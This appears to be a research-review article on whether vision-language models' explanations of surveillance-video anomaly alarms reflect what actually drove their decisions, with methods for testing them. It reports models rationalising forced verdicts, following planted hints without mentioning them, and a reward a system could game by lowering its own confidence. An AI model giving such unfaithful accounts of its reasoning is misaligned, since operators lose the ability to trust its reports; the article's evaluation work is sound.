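The size of the loss also depends on how much noise is added to the real features that the diffusion model starts from. These features are only partly noised, so much of the original information survives. When the outcome chains were removed, the loss was 0.4 to 1.1 points with little noise and 10.8 to 19.4 points with twice the default noise. The loss of 4.23 to 6.78 points therefore can't be read as the share of the decision that depends on the event, but it is useful for comparing interventions under the same setting.

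### Whose graph, and which alarm?

The graph describes the video as Qwen3-VL parsed it. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev had two other models, InternVideo3 and Gemma-4, write graphs for the same videos. The models broadly agreed on the agents, actions and outcomes, but not on the links between them. Agreement on links had an F1 of 0.138 to 0.250 for the same video, compared with 0.111 to 0.167 for two different videos of the same crime. An "outcome chain" is made of these links, so using another model's graphs might have changed which nodes were removed. All the audit results use Qwen3-VL's graphs.

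The chains also include ordinary events. If a passer-by opens a door while the man snatches the bag, the mask removes both, and the audit can't show which one the detector relied on. Removing a single node on an outcome chain is no more informative, since it raised the AUC of all six detectors by only 0.04 to 0.28 points.

The results describe how a detector behaves across a dataset and don't explain any single alarm. In the appendix, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev apply the masks to single film scenes, using a simple weakly supervised detector. In one film, masking the node "Man" changed average precision by less than 0.01 in one scene and lowered it from 0.600 to 0.399 in another. In other videos, average precision rose even though a mask lowered most of the scores, because the abnormal frames still ranked above the normal ones.

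The method doesn't work on Holmes-VAU either, because Holmes-VAU doesn't compute its scores from the features that ETU changes. So the audit covers detectors that give no explanation, while Holmes-VAU, whose explanations prompted the question, has had only the three-video check. Even for the detectors it covers, the audit doesn't test written explanations, so someone would still have to compare a caption with the audit's findings.

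### Does a model's stated reasoning match its answer?

Several recent tests change something around a vision-language model's answer and check whether its stated reasoning keeps up. Few of them use surveillance footage.

| Test | Material | What the researchers change |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Anomaly test sets, including surveillance video (UCF-Crime) | The verdict |
| Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SEEK-VAU* | Anomaly videos | The frames cited as the trigger |
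| Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* | Simulated collisions and everyday videos, no surveillance | The regions or objects cited |
| Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say* | Still images, no surveillance | A misleading hint |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* | Visual reasoning tasks, no surveillance | The visual and written steps of the reasoning |

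For 10,000 clips from UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and UBnormal, Huang and colleagues replaced the verdict on the first line of the model's output with the opposite one and let the model write the explanation. The judges then counted the explanations that supported the forced verdict and fitted the reference description poorly.

If the first line said that a harmless scene was abnormal, plain Qwen3.5-9B usually went on to describe evidence of something abnormal. Its explanation matched the verdict in the first line for 85% to 86% of the clips, compared with 36% to 37% for the version that Huang and colleagues had retrained to bring its verdicts into line with its hidden states. Both versions give the verdict and the explanation in one generation, so that design doesn't prevent rationalisation.

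For the system with a separate captioner, explanations agreed with the forced verdict 94% of the time. Captions written independently of the verdict couldn't agree with it that often, so the captioner presumably received the forced verdict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't give a full causal account. An explanation that doesn't change to fit a false verdict depends on the video, but the original verdict may have depended on something else in the same video. Their "faithfulness" grade also compares the explanation with a reference description, so it measures correctness.

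#### Removing what the model cites

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained models with two to three billion parameters to cite a time and a box in the frame for each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out the cited boxes and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. The figures below combine several models.

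| What they blacked out | Correct answers that became wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes, simulated collisions | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Cited boxes, everyday videos | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Cited objects in every frame, everyday videos | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On the everyday videos, the answers hardly depended on the cited boxes. The boxes were still reasonably accurate, since 60% to 62% of them matched an object detector's location for the named object, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes. A test like AnomGround, which checks whether the regions match the event, would not have revealed this lack of dependence.

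The third row suggests why. The models cited two frames, but the named objects were visible in about 14 of the 16, so blacking out the boxes left most of the evidence in place. Covering the objects in every frame made a clear difference. Likewise, if a robber stays in view for ten seconds, covering him only in the cited frames would leave most of the evidence visible.

Roughly half of the effect in the third row comes from putting black boxes anywhere in the frame, which is why the control matters. A small difference is also ambiguous, because the model may not use the cited region, or it may use it but find the same information elsewhere. When the cited boxes were blacked out, the models usually cited a different box in the same frame, which fits the explanation that they found the information elsewhere. The test measures necessity, meaning whether the answer changes without the evidence,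 but not sufficiency, meaning whether the evidence alone would produce the same answer.

Wang and colleagues build both ideas into training for anomaly videos. Their system searches a video in several rounds and labels the frames it selects as the lead-up, trigger or aftermath of an event. One reward requires the selected frames to support the conclusion by themselves. Another rewards a drop in confidence when the trigger frames are missing:

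reward = max(0, confidence with all selected frames − confidence without the trigger frames).

If removing the trigger frames lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.35, the reward is 0.55. This encourages the system to cite frames that matter, but it also trains the system on the test itself. The system reports its own confidence, so it could learn to lower it whenever trigger frames are missing. The reward also has no control in which other frames are removed. An independent check after training would need a different kind of deletion and a matched control.

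#### Planting a misleading hint

Rahimiakbar and colleagues put misleading hints into questions about still images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly named the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong colour, it chose that colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its reasoning never mentioned the marks. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong answer, it chose the wrong colour in 49 scenes and failed to mention any hint in only six.

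The explanations mentioned the hints more often, while the answers got worse. The explanations were also incomplete, since those for 35 of the 49 wrong answers mentioned only the written hint. Asking the model to state its evidence first reduced the number of unmentioned hints on 40 matched scenes from six to none, but the number of wrong answers stayed at 39.

Surveillance footage has natural hints of this kind, such as a caption reading "suspect" on a clip from the news. A model could flag the clip because of the caption and then describe a man behaving suspiciously. Evaluators could add such captions to harmless clips and check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the caption.

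Liu, Pan and colleagues altered the visual and written parts of a model's reasoning separately and measured how much its answer changed. They found that the visual part was unfaithful. They blame training that rewards models for including visual steps without checking whether the steps are right.

### Testing one alarm

An evaluator can combine these methods to investigate why a system flagged a particular clip. The system needs to give a probability, because a yes/no answer could stay the same even when the probability changes a lot.

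Fixed cameras make it easier to remove the man in the red jacket, because the evaluator can fill his outline in every frame with the same part of the picture from a moment when nobody was there. This looks more natural than a black box, although shadows and changes in light can still reveal the edit.

Any edit may lower the score a little, so removing the cited person is not enough on its own. The evaluator can also remove patches of the same size and movement at 19 other positions that avoid the people. If position made no difference, removing the cited person would cause the largest of the 20 drops only one time in 20. This takes 21 model runs per alarm, including the original clip, which is practical for an investigation but not for every alert.

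| Test | What a result can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited person from every frame | A large drop means the alarm needed that person | Whether the snatch mattered or only the person's presence |
| Play the clip backwards, so that taking the bag looks like handing it over | An unchanged score and text mean that "snatches" didn't rest on the order of events | Whether a drop comes from the changed meaning or from unnatural movement |
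| Put the same people and actions in another setting | A large drop means the place mattered | Whether relying on the place was a mistake |
| Score ordinary footage from the same camera | A high score means the alarm didn't need the event | What else in the scene raised the score |
| Force the opposite verdict | An explanation that defends it follows the verdict more than the video | What the original verdict depended on |
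| Ask for the explanation several times | Large changes mean that any one version is unreliable | Whether a stable explanation is faithful |

A model isn't always wrong to rely on location, since a fight is normal in a boxing ring but not in the audience. Its explanation is unfaithful only if it omits the location when the location determined whether the model flagged the event, for example by reporting "two men fighting" when the model would have ignored the same fight in the ring.

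Playing the clip backwards is worth trying because shuffling the frames made almost no difference to the model that Gu and colleagues tested. A model like that may write "takes the bag" even though its decision doesn't depend on whether the person is taking the bag or giving it.

A hypothetical question, like the one in the Holmes-VAU check, is more informative when the evaluator also makes the change. The evaluator asks the model whether it would still flag the clip without the man in the red jacket, then removes him and runs the clip again. If the model answers "no" but its score stays at 0.90, its account of its own decision is wrong. If its answers match its scores over many alarms and many kinds of change, operators have some reason to rely on the explanations, at least for those kinds of change.
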